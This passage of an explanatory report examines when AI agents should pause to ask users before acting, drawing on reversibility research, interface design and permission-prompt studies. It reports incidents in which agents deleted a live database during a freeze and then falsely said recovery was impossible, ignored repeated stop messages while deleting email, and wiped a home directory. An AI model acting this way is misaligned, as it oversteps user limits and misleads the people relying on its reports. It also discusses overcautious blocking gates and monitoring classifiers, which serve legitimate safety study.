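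Undoing an edit also becomes riskier with time, because other people may have made changes since. In another test, an agent edited a file and a second person later changed a different paragraph. In all four versions of the test, restoring the saved copy erased both the agent's edit and the second person's work. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, removed only the agent's edit. When both changes were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged. Version control carries a similar risk, since a common way to undo the latest commit, or saved set of changes, is to move the project back by one commit. If a colleague has committed something after the agent, that command removes the colleague's commit and leaves the agent's in place.

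Many repairs also have a deadline, such as when a mail service empties its trash folder, a cancellation period ends, or a scheduled mailing goes out. The shop owner can correct a wrong price without loss until the first customer orders at that price.

### How an agent can misjudge it

An agent usually has the command, its arguments and a short description of the tool. It may have no information about backups or who has already read a file. Tool descriptions are also only a rough guide. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's maker add hints such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into their five levels and compared the results with their own draft ratings of 481 tools. The two differed for 118, partly because the hints can't show that a repair is possible at a cost.

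Their ratings are also uncertain. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving suggestions from an AI system, he agreed with 75 and raised 67. He is a co-author, so his review is not an independent measure of accuracy, but it suggests that even people who study the question can't easily rate a tool from its description.

An agent may not know whether its action took place. Suppose it charges a customer $1,200 for a subscription, the payment service takes the money, and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the agent tries again, the customer pays twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in 2,880 pairs of trials, each with one normal run and one in which the confirmation went missing. The agents succeeded in 83.5% of the normal runs. In the pairs where they succeeded in the normal run, they recovered from the lost confirmation only 46.7% of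 the time. Agents that simply retried duplicated an outside effect in 53.3% of trials.

The main study used two small open models, though commercial models showed the same gap between doing a task and recovering from a fault. A service can prevent duplicates by accepting a unique key with each request and ignoring requests that repeat a key. The agents caused no duplicates when the service did this, but only three of the 12 test tasks involved such a service. Whether an agent can retry safely therefore depends largely on how someone else built the service.

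An agent can be wrong about reversibility in either direction. If it wrongly believes it can recall a mailing, it will see no value in asking first and will send it. If it believes a repairable action is permanent, it will ask needlessly beforehand, or tell the user afterwards that nothing can be done.

### The Replit and OpenClaw incidents

Two well-known incidents show the harm that can result when an agent doesn't pause. In both, the user had clearly told the agent not to act and the instruction was not mistaken, so the incidents are not evidence of how agents handle an instruction that looks wrong.

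Replit lets people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing the agent during a freeze meant to prevent changes to live systems. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent nevertheless deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to the Japanese technology site @IT, Lemkin had told the agent 11 times in ordinary language not to make changes.

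The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back. In posts that LatestLY reproduced, he wrote that Replit had "assured" him its rollback feature did not cover databases and that all earlier versions were gone. He tried it anyway and reported, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." A Replit spokesperson gave a similar account in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, saying the agent had "hallucinated" and that the company's checkpoints had reversed the damage. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have treated a repairable loss as permanent. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged it.

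Replit responded by having its agent search the company's documentation before answering questions about recovery. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, also announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode for the agent. Separating the databases is the most dependable of these changes because it works even if the agent ignores or misunderstands an instruction.

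The second incident involved OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI director at Meta, asked it to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. According to her post, quoted in Willison (2026), she also told it, "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software compacted the conversation, replacing earlier text with a shorter version to make room, and lost the instruction to wait.

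The agent began deleting email. Yue sent it messages over about three minutes, including "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reproduced a later exchange in which she told the agent that it stopped only when she killed all its processes. The log includes plans to "trash" everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. If that command moved messages to a trash folder, Yue could have restored them until the mail service deleted them.

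Agents that work for a long time are known to lose instructions like hers. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists dropped user constraints among the ways compaction can fail. A block in the surrounding software would have stayed in force even after her instruction was gone from the conversation.

@IT also describes a case from December 2025 in which a user could not recover the deleted data. The user had asked the coding agent Claude Code to tidy the packages in an old project, and the agent ran a delete command that covered the user's entire home directory, including stored passwords.

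### Small and large losses, reversible or not

The right response depends on both stakes (the loss if nobody repairs the error) and reversibility. People often treat the two as one scale of danger, but they can vary independently.

| Loss | Reversible? | Example in the shop | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Yes | Renaming a product photo | Do it and mention the doubt |
| Small | No | Ordering a $5 roll of labels that may be the wrong size | Order it and mention the doubt |
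| Large | Yes | Rebuilding the order database from a doubtful instruction, with a backup | Contested |
| Large | No | Paying a $20,000 invoice to an account number that looks wrong | Pause |

Agents shouldn't ask merely because they can't undo something, as the small, irreversible case shows. Suppose the labels have a 30% chance of being wrong and the owner would catch 95% of errors if asked. Asking is then worth about $1.43, less than most people's time is worth. Asking is worth more if the agent makes the same doubtful purchase every day, because the small losses add up and one answer could prevent them all.

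A gate based only on reversibility stops far more often than this. Waghmare and Sufi applied their policy to recorded runs of ordinary tasks, and only 119 of 770 successful runs would have gone through without a request for approval. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) went further and blocked any change that its system couldn't find a good enough way to undo. This raised the average score of four of the six models on airline tasks, but it helped in only eight of all 18 combinations of model and task type. On retail tasks, the score of Qwen3.5-27B, the strongest model on the airline tasks, fell from 0.383 to 0.173. Blocking is harsher than asking, and the scores don't measure prevented harm, so these results are better evidence of such a gate's drawbacks than of its benefits.

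The large, reversible case is contested, with good arguments on both sides. If restoring the database is certain and quick, asking adds little, and a user who gets many requests may approve this one without reading it. But restoring the database doesn't recover the orders the shop missed while it was down, and any doubt about the backup matters more when the stakes are high. Suppose losing the database would cost $100,000, there is a 5% chance that the agent has misread the instruction, and the backup fails 2% of the time. Asking the same attentive owner is then worth $95. With the same chances and a $100 loss, asking would be worth less than ten cents.

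The agent should proceed only after someone has tested the backup, and it should tell the owner before starting. If it can't confirm that the backup works, it should treat the action as irreversible and ask. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme has a similar condition. A backup makes an action count as restorable only if the system confirms the backup beforehand. Otherwise, the action returns to its original grade.

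### Undo or "Are you sure?"

Interface designers argued about this choice long before agents existed. Salon (2000) described interface designer Jef Raskin's view that people quickly get used to routine procedures, so after seeing a confirmation box a few times, they click "OK" even when they should click "Cancel". David Platt made the same complaint in Microsoft's developer magazine, writing in *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine* that he had never seen such a box save anyone.

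Raskin's son Aza developed the argument in List Apart's *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*. It has four steps:

1. People turn frequent actions into habits, and closing a window and clicking "OK" soon becomes a single movement.
2. A louder warning doesn't break the habit, because people want to get rid of it faster.
3. A warning that demands an unusual response, such as typing the name of the thing to delete, moves attention to the typing and away from the decision.
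4. Since people will still make mistakes, the software should let them recover afterwards.

His model was Gmail, which deletes a message at once and shows a link to undo it. The message also stays in the trash for a while, so people who notice a mistake later can still recover it.

*"Are You Sure?" vs. Undo*, a 2020 UXmatters column, also favors undo, based on its author's experience. The author first moved the confirmation from a pop-up into the list that the user was editing. People liked it, but some still deleted items by accident, so the author switched to undo. The column adds that undo is hard to build for databases. Aza Raskin's readers raised related problems, such as what undo should do in a shared document if someone else has typed since the edit.

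The argument also applies to permission prompts for agents, which people tend to approve by habit too, but it is weaker in one respect because people may take longer to notice an agent's mistakes. Someone who deletes the wrong message by hand often realizes it within seconds, while the undo link is still on the screen, but may not check an agent's work until the next day. An undo period for agents therefore has to be much longer.

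The argument is also limited to effects the system controls. Gmail can reverse a deletion because it controls both the inbox and the trash. It can't control a message in someone else's inbox, so a mail program can offer to undo sending only by delaying the message. One of Raskin's readers objected that such a delay would annoy anyone who uses email for urgent business. For effects outside the system, the designer must still choose between delaying the action and asking the user first.

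### Making an action reversible

An agent can often remove the need to ask by changing how it does the work.

| Method | How it works | What it costs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | The agent saves the current state first | Storage, and time to restore | The copy is incomplete, or restoring it erases later work |
| Dry run | A tool lists the changes without making them | An extra step, and someone has to read the list | The tool has no such mode, or the data changes before the real run |
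| Archiving | The agent moves items out of sight instead of deleting them | Storage and clutter | The archive empties itself, or the law requires real deletion |
| Draft | The agent prepares the message and the user sends it | The user's time | The user doesn't look before the deadline |
| Staged release | The agent applies a change to a few people first | Delay, and harm to the first few | The error doesn't show up in the first group |
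| Rollback tool | Software records an agent's changes and reverses them | Setting it up, and slower work in some cases | The effects have reached an outside system |

Backups are the most familiar way to make an action reversible, but they may replace few questions. In Waghmare and Sufi's recorded runs, their policy would have triggered 1,904 approval requests during ordinary tasks. Automatic backups of private files would have removed one of them. Most of the others concerned actions that a saved file couldn't reverse. The runs covered two test collections and a single model, so a coding agent that mostly edits files might benefit much more.

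A staged release would suit a change to the shop's checkout page, because a fault would soon appear as failed orders. It would work less well for the sale email. If the agent sent the message to 100 of the 4,000 customers and waited an hour, fewer people would see a wrong date. But those customers would have no reason to suspect the date, so they might not complain until the day of the sale.

Some companies have a person review an agent's changes before they become permanent. IT Brew describes an agent that updated job records for a cleaning business and could overwrite good ones. The consultant who installed it added a second agent, which holds new records in a temporary folder and notifies an employee, who can undo an overwrite. Another adviser recommends leaving critical steps to an ordinary script that saves an "undo file" with the original state or the exact reverse operation. With either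 method, the ability to recover doesn't depend on the agent's judgment.

### What rollback tools can do

Undoing an agent's work is harder than rewinding a chat, because deleting messages doesn't reverse a file change or recall a request to another service. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores the agent's context and its working environment together, while keeping a memory of the failed attempt. Many products are more limited. According to *ChronoMem* (2026), the rewind function in Google's Agent Development Kit covers a single session and doesn't reverse changes to outside systems or to data stored for the user or the whole application.

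Within those limits, reversal can be fast. *Cordon* (2026) holds a group of changes in a staging area and discards them if the group fails. Its median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds over 15 trials, but it was slower overall on some tasks that deleted many items, because the agent had more work to do after the rollback. *Atomix* (2026) retries failed steps, compensates for effects that have already escaped, and removes duplicates. In a test where tool calls had a 30% chance of failing, agents using it completed 57% of 30 retail tasks with nothing left to clean up, compared with 0% to 7% for six alternatives. The other 43% of tasks were either not completed or left something to clean up.

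Zhai and colleagues studied a situation closer to a mistaken instruction, in which the user changes a request while the agent is working. Their method finds the earliest step that conflicts with the new request, reverses or compensates for the work from that point, and continues from there. In 1,008 runs, it produced results as good as starting again while discarding 14.6 times fewer completed steps. But the tools were simulated, and each was labeled with its correct reversibility class. An agent that misjudged a tool's class could roll back and wrongly treat the damage as undone.

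There is a proof that no planning method can avoid the extra work of compensating for a conflicting action once the agent has taken it. Even a more capable model can't unsend an email. Developers can, however, add ways to cancel actions to the agent's tools and leave irreversible steps until last.

Such tools are still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep information over long periods, found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and methods for reversing outside effects were even rarer. Commercial products have the same limit. Rubrik, a security company, sells a tool that returns files, databases and code to an earlier snapshot, but its head of AI told IT Brew that bank transfers and other actions outside a customer's own systems are harder to undo.

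If an agent archives the wrong 340 products because the owner named the wrong category, there is no error to trigger an automatic rollback, as there can be when a connection drops. Only a person can decide to reverse the change. The agent should therefore explain in its note both its doubt and how to undo the action: "I archived the 340 products in Garden, although you mentioned clearing out winter stock. You can restore them from the archive until 30 June."

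## What it costs to stop and wait

An agent that pauses before a doubtful step has nothing to undo, but waiting has its own downsides. The decision rule represented them with a single number, c, but in practice some grow much faster than others while the agent waits.

### The parts of the cost

Every question takes some of the user's attention. The shop owner has to read it, recall the sale, decide and reply. Typing the answer may take only ten seconds, but finding their place again in their other work may take several minutes.

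The agent also sits idle while it waits. This costs little in itself unless the owner rents a computer for it by the hour. The delay matters when something else depends on the result. If the agent finishes a stock report at noon instead of midnight and nobody opens it until Friday, the delay does no harm.

The owner and the agent both lose context during a long wait. An owner who answers the next morning may have forgotten why the date was in doubt and need to reread the conversation. The agent can reload the conversation, but meanwhile a colleague may have edited the price list, or a login may have expired. The software may also have compacted the conversation and dropped an instruction, as happened with Summer Yue's inbox. When the agent resumes, it should therefore recheck whatever its question relied on.

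Some situations also get worse while nobody acts. If the shop's website lists a $200 coat for $20, every hour the agent waits for permission to correct the price may bring more orders at a loss. In other cases, the harm depends on a deadline. If a courier collects at 5 p.m., an hour's delay in the morning makes no difference, but missing the collection by one minute can delay a parcel by a day.

### The same question in a live chat and overnight

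Suppose the owner asks an agent to prepare new prices for 3,000 products, for a sale that opens at 9 a.m. the next day. The job takes six hours. Three hours in, the agent realizes that it has been assuming the prices on the owner's list include sales tax, but doesn't know whether they do.

The table shows what it costs to ask about an assumption that turns out to be right, both during the working day and at 9 p.m., when the owner won't reply until 8 a.m. The figures are invented, with the owner's time at $60 an hour and a late opening at $150 an hour.

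| Part of the cost | Owner at the keyboard | Owner away until 8 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and lost context | One minute, $1 | Ten minutes, including rereading, $10 |
| Idle time | One minute | 11 hours |
| Harm from the delay | None | The sale opens two hours late, $300 |
| Total | $1 | $310 |

The idle time adds no separate cost here, because its only effect is to delay the sale's opening. If the sale opened on Friday instead, asking the question overnight would cost about $10.

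If asking about the sale email cost $1, the agent should ask whenever the chance of an error was above about 0.1%. If asking cost $310, the agent should ask only when that chance was above about 27%.

Most stretches of agent work seem short enough that stopping to ask would cause little delay. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives Anthropic's figures for its coding agent, Claude Code. The median stretch without human intervention was about 45 seconds, after which the user is probably still looking at the screen. The 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. After that long, the user has probably turned to something else. Long stretches are rare, but they contain more work than short ones, so they account for more of the work than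 their number suggests.

The delay a question causes also depends on how many other agents are asking the same person. Suppose someone supervises ten agents, each agent asks two questions an hour, and each question takes three minutes, including the time to return to other work. Answering them fills the whole hour. An eleventh agent would create a queue that keeps growing, and each of its questions would delay all the agents behind it. An agent that considers only the three minutes its user spends on a question will overlook this delay to other agents.

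### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

Anthropic's employees already work somewhat like this. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied how the company's staff use its model, Claude, drawing on employment and usage records, productivity figures, staff surveys and 17 interviews. By August 2026, interactive agents, which individual employees direct, worked six hours for every hour of employee work. In the company's research organizations the ratio was 19 to one, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*.

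Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person.

Clarifying questions may account for only part of the 80% of session time that agents spend waiting. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes the waiting as pauses for instructions, decisions, feedback or approvals, so an agent that has finished its task and needs a new one may count as waiting too. If a tenth of the waiting came from clarifying questions, removing them all would shorten the sessions by only 8%.

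Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write. Non-technical staff would need half the working week. The estimate assumes 0.75 words per token (the unit of text a model produces) and a reading speed of 250 words a minute (Hochstein, 2026, *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*). The results vary widely between departments.

| Department | Hours needed to read one week's output |
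|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

The engineers could not read all of the agents' output in a week, because it would take 424 hours and a week has only 168. At the assumed speed, 424 hours of reading is about 6.4 million words. Nobody needs to read most of that, since the output can include intermediate steps and code that a test can check, so the volume of text is an upper limit on the attention the agents require. Still, the estimate suggests that a note about a doubtful date needs to be prominent, because few people will find it by reading everything.

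Neither figure measures what is lost when an agent pauses. Hochstein points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent may do no harm if its user is doing something more valuable.

The interviews show more directly how the questions burden users. One engineer described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention." Another compared the agents to children who show as much alarm over an unopened juice box as over a bleeding finger. Hochstein connects this to an older paper by Gary Klein, David Woods and three colleagues on making automation a "team player". Two of the paper's requirements are that an agent model the beliefs and behavior of the people it works with, and observe them to identify their current state and intentions. An agent that can't tell whether its user is busy can still help by saying in its question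 how urgent it is: "No hurry. I need this before 5 p.m., and I have other work until then."

Employees also spend time managing the demand for their attention. The study calls this "meta-work", which includes building tools to see what agents are doing and monitoring their progress. Business Today reported that its share of interactive sessions rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. The share was highest in the infrastructure group, at 29%. Some employees have set up one agent to sort the requests from the others. This protects their attention, but the sorting agent can misjudge which requests are urgent.

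The evidence comes from a single company that sells the product in question. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* says that two of the four researchers are economists at Anthropic, and that they caution that much of what the company does can't be copied across the economy. Anthropic had also tripled in size within a year, and one employee told the researchers about constant pressure to use Claude for everything. The 80% figure is a poor forecast for a shop owner who has only one agent to manage. The owner may also be harder to reach than an engineer at a desk, which would make each wait longer.

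### The hospital alert that stopped too much

A pause can also harm someone who never sees the question. In a randomized trial published in 2010, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues measured both the benefit and the harm of an almost complete block.

The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause serious bleeding. Hospital ordering software can warn a clinician who orders both, but clinicians ignore many warnings, especially those they think unimportant. The researchers therefore built an alert that was nearly a "hard stop". It essentially prevented clinicians from prescribing the two drugs together, according to *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016), a summary on AHRQ PSNet, the US government's patient-safety site.

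The trial began in August 2006 at two academic medical centers in Philadelphia. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to receive either the new alert or the hospitals' standard practice. They counted a "desired response" if the clinician went ten minutes without reordering the drug that had triggered the alert.

| | Near hard stop | Standard practice |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 194 | 148 |
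| Desired responses | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

Penn Medicine, the university health system where Strom worked, described this as a fourfold improvement. If the clinicians in the first group had responded at the control group's rate, they would have given about 26 desired responses instead of 111, so the alert changed about 85 orders. Clinicians still reordered the drug within ten minutes after 83 of the 194 alerts.

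The university's review board ended the trial early, after six months, because four patients in the hard-stop group had waited too long for drugs they needed, two for warfarin and two for the antibiotic. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reported delays of up to three days. Penn Medicine said that none of the four came to harm.

That is about one known delay for every 21 orders the alert changed. Whether the benefit outweighed the harm depends on how many of those 85 orders would have caused bleeding, and on how badly a delay could have harmed a patient with a blood clot or a severe infection. The ten-minute measure can't settle this, because a clinician who chose a safer antibiotic and one who gave up and left the patient untreated both count as desired responses.

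The trial's result is unusual among studies of alerts. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing. Most of the studies that followed patients' health also reported a benefit. The review mentions the four delays as an exception, along with a study in which surgical infections rose after hospitals introduced an alert to shorten antibiotic use in heart surgery.

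Designers of agents can learn two things from the Philadelphia trial. They should measure what a pause holds up as well as how many errors it prevents, because the count of prevented errors alone made this alert look like a clear success. They should also give people with a good reason a quick way past a strict block, because the alert responded to the combination of drugs, but the right treatment also depended on the patient's condition.

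### Early and late questions

The timing of a question affects both how long it delays the work and how much the answer can help. Suppose the agent in the pricing job starts at 6 p.m. and spends the first hour matching product names to codes. It spends the next five hours calculating prices, all of which depend on the tax question. The prices stay in a draft file until the owner publishes them.

If the agent asks before the owner leaves, it finishes at midnight with the right prices. If it doesn't notice the problem until 9 p.m., it can stop until the owner replies at 8 a.m., or finish using its best assumption and leave a note. The table shows when the correct prices would be ready.

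| What the agent does | Assumption right | Assumption wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Asks at 6 p.m. | Midnight | Midnight |
| Stops at 9 p.m. and waits | 11 a.m. | 1 p.m. |
| Continues at 9 p.m. and leaves a note | Midnight | 1 p.m. |

Stopping at 9 p.m. is never faster than continuing. If the assumption is wrong, the agent has to redo the prices from 7 p.m. onwards either way, which takes five hours after the owner replies. If the assumption is right, continuing saves 11 hours. Stopping can save only three hours of computing. A late question to an absent user is therefore often the worst choice, provided the remaining work has no side effects and the user will read the note before publishing anything.

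This changes if the agent publishes each price as it calculates it. Customers could then order at wrong prices all night, and stopping at 9 p.m. would limit the loss.

An agent knows least at the start of a task, so an early question might be unnecessary. It might ask about sales tax when the answer is on an invoice in the same folder. It also can't ask about a problem it hasn't found yet, such as a supplier's list with two different prices for each of 80 products. A later question can be more precise, because the agent can name the products and show both prices.

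An agent can get much of the benefit of both proceeding and pausing to ask by reading before it starts. In the first ten minutes, it could open every file it will need, look for contradictions, try to resolve them from other documents, and then ask about any that remain. The owner waits ten minutes at most for these questions and can do something else meanwhile. Reading first won't catch problems that appear only during the work, such as a calculation that produces a negative price.

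In general, the best time to ask is the last moment when the user is available and no work depends on the answer yet. For the tax question, that would be 7 p.m. if the owner stayed late, but 6:15 p.m. if the owner was about to leave. An agent that doesn't know the user's plans can ask when they expect to be away, although this means asking an additional question.

### One batch of questions

If an agent has several questions before a long run, it should usually ask them together. Suppose each of five questions takes one minute to answer, and the owner needs three minutes to get back to other work after each interruption. Asking all five together takes eight minutes of the owner's time instead of 20, because the owner is interrupted only once.

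Batching no longer saves time if the batch includes questions the agent didn't need to ask. If only one of the five had mattered, asking it alone would have taken four minutes. The owner may also answer a long list carelessly, which makes them more likely to miss a real error. The agent should leave out any question whose answer wouldn't change the work, put the most important one first, and suggest an answer to each so that the owner can reply "yes to all except 3".

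Some questions depend on the answers to others. For example, whether to round prices up or down matters only if the owner wants them rounded. The agent can ask both questions at once: "Should I round the prices, and if so, up or down?" If there are more than one or two such branches, a short live conversation is easier to follow than a list.

### Continuing with unaffected work

An agent waiting for an answer rarely has to stop all its work. If the doubt concerns 80 garden products out of 3,000, the agent can price the other 2,920 overnight and leave the 80 for the morning. At the same speed, those would take less than ten minutes once the owner replied, so the sale can open on time.

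This works only if the agent is right about what the answer affects. The 80 products may appear in bundles with other products, or on a "best deals" page that the agent builds from all the prices, so it should list the products it has held back and anything that uses their prices. A partial result can also be worse than none. A price list with gaps is harmless in a draft, but if the agent publishes it, customers may see half the garden range at the old price and half at the new one.

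### A default that takes effect after a deadline

The agent can also limit the wait by stating what it will do if it gets no reply. Suppose it finishes the sale email at 10 p.m. and writes to the owner: "14 June is a Sunday. I plan to send this at 9:30 a.m. with 'Monday 15 June' unless you tell me otherwise." This is still a flag, but the added time gives the owner a better chance of stopping the mailing.

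Using the earlier figures, the expected cost is $372 if the agent sends the email at once while the owner is away. Suppose waiting until 9:30 a.m. gives the owner an 80% chance of reading the message in time and a 15% chance of reading it too late. The expected cost then falls to $84, plus any harm from the overnight delay. A full pause would cost $30 plus any harm from waiting, which has no upper limit if the owner has lost their phone. Compared with a full pause, the deadline somewhat increases the risk of a wrong date but limits the delay.

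The message has to state the doubt, the planned action, the deadline with its time zone, and how to stop the action, so that the owner can answer quickly. The agent should set the deadline by when the owner is likely to be available. An eight-hour deadline set at 10 p.m. gives a sleeping owner almost no time, while one hour during the working day may be enough.

### When silence can't count as an answer

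An agent that proceeds by default after a deadline takes silence as consent, but the owner may not have seen the message. Going ahead is therefore unsafe when the loss would be large and impossible to repair. Suppose the account number on a $20,000 invoice has a 30% chance of being wrong, and the owner has a 20% chance of missing the message. Paying if the deadline passes without a reply then has an expected loss of $1,200 from missed messages alone. If the supplier charges $50 for late payment, the agent should keep waiting and send another message.

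An agent also can't treat silence as permission when the user has withheld it. Yue had told her agent not to act until she said so. If it had set a deadline and gone ahead when she didn't reply, it would have replaced her rule with its own. Nor can the agent rely on the owner's silence when the loss would fall on other people, such as customers whose data it would share. They haven't seen the question, so the owner's silence doesn't show that they accept the risk.

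Doing nothing is the safer default in these cases, but in others it is dangerous. In the Philadelphia hospitals, if nobody found a way past the alert, the patient went without the drug. An agent should compare the harm of acting with the harm of continuing to wait, and default to whichever the user could better recover from. If both could be serious, the agent needs someone else to ask. A hospital can send an unanswered question to another clinician on duty, and a shop owner about to board a night flight can name an employee to answer in their place.

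## Whether people catch the mistake

Asking the shop owner, or the employee who answers in their place, prevents a loss only if the answer corrects the error, and a note helps only if someone reads it in time. In the decision rule, m is the chance that the answer fails to correct the error, and n is the chance that the user notices the note. The values used for m and n were guesses, except for the 13.6% rate for an inattentive owner, which comes from an experiment with permission prompts.

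### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Claude Code used to ask users by default to approve commands and file changes. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced auto mode as the new default for most individual and team plans. In this mode, a second model, called a classifier, reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. It blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user.

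Anthropic supported the change with an experiment on how well people review such prompts, described in the Japanese technology site ITmedia's *「危険コマンド停止率、AIは89％、人間だと14％」 Claude Codeが「自動モード」をデフォルトにした理由*. Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid testers through a research firm for coding sessions in a dedicated environment, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a plainly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage. Anthropic also checked whether auto mode would have blocked the same commands.

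| | Testers | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands stopped | 143 (13.6%) | 937 (89%) |
| Commands that only this reviewer stopped | 6 | 800 |

These counts imply that both reviewers stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110. Adding the testers' judgment to the classifier's would have raised the number of commands stopped only from 937 to 943. The testers caught about 5% of the 116 commands that the classifier let through.

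The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as they went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) calls this approval fatigue, meaning that people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. Some may not have read it, and others may have missed the danger or decided that damage to a test environment didn't matter. Showing fewer prompts would help with fatigue, but a tester who can't interpret a command needs a clearer description of what it does.

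### Approvals in ordinary use

People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in everyday use. Anthropic put the figure at 93% in March 2026. Most of the commands are probably routine and safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them. The experiment is better evidence of inattention because every tester saw a command that they should have stopped.

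Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code asks them to approve, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This may be partly because they pay more attention to plans, which come up less often and describe the work in ordinary language. Users may also have more to say about plans. In an analysis of coding sessions, Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but 20% of the decisions about how to do the work.

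The 39% is not a rate of caught errors, because a user may reject a sound plan for being too ambitious, or because seeing it written down has changed their mind. It does show that people don't approve everything an agent proposes. A question about when a sale starts is closer to a plan than to a shell command, because it concerns what the user wants and takes no technical knowledge to answer.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. A model rated the severity of any harm in each session on a scale where deleting rows from a live database was a 7 out of 10. Actions the user had not explicitly requested caused harm rated 7 or higher in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people who prefer manual approval may work on riskier systems. The monitoring may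 also have flagged the two kinds of session for different reasons.

### Limits of the experiment

Anthropic ran the experiment to support a change to its own product, so it had an interest in human review scoring poorly. Its testers were also paid to work in someone else's environment. A developer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully, though the 97% approval rate gives little reason to expect much improvement.

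These results apply less directly to mistaken instructions, mainly because the dangerous prompts contained a bad command from the agent. The testers had to notice that the agent was about to do something they had never requested. In the sale email, the owner made the mistake and the agent has already found it, so the owner only has to supply the right date.

The classifier's 89% is also a poor guide to how often it would catch this kind of mistake. It checks for dangerous actions, so it might allow an email to 4,000 customers because the owner asked for it, even if the text contains an impossible date. If it blocked the email for going outside the shop, the owner still wouldn't learn about the date. Willison accepts that auto mode is safer than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it would have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. A blocking rate also has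 to be read alongside the number of harmless commands blocked, since a check that blocked everything would score 100%.

### A rare question about one's own instruction

An owner is probably more likely to catch a mistake when asked a specific question than when shown a permission prompt. The owner knows the subject, the question points to the exact problem, and the owner can't answer "Sunday or Monday?" by clicking "allow". If the agent asks only once a week, the owner also hasn't spent the past hour clicking through similar questions.

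Making prompts rare probably isn't enough. The early testers had seen few prompts and still missed most of the dangerous commands. People may also judge a check by how often it changes anything. In an Inc. Russia article on AI at work, a Drexel University professor observed that when a system works reliably for months, employees get used to checks that rarely change the result. If an agent asks only one question a week, always about something trivial, its user could learn to ignore its questions and miss an important one.

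The owner may also take the question as a failure to read the instruction and reply, "As I said, the 14th", which settles nothing.

TecnoAndroid's *Claude Code, la modalità auto ora è predefinita su Pro e Max* describes an informal trial with a mistaken instruction. The tester filled a folder with fake backups and asked the agent to delete old ones left over from a migration "months ago". The agent found that the files were only hours old and didn't look like ordinary backup archives. It offered a menu of options instead of deleting them, with "wait, let me check" already selected. It also suggested another place to free up space.

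This was a specific question about a false statement in the user's request, and pressing Enter without reading it would have kept the files. But the tester had planted the discrepancy and knew the right answer. The trial is evidence that an agent can ask such a question, but it didn't measure how often an unsuspecting user would answer correctly.

An experiment could measure that directly by giving people a task with a correct date on one page, getting them to pass on a wrong date from another, and comparing how many correct it after a permission prompt, a specific question or a note. The size of any improvement would affect the decision rule. For the sent sale email, with an owner who heeds 13.6% of notes, each rise of ten percentage points in a question's success rate adds $60 to the value of asking. Asking is worth about $49 if questions also succeed 13.6% of the time, and about $267 if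 they succeed half the time.

### Questions that suggest an answer

An agent will often have a guess about what the person meant. A study of 50 professional analysts suggests that including the guess in the question, as in "I assume you mean Monday 15 June?", can turn the question into a request for agreement.

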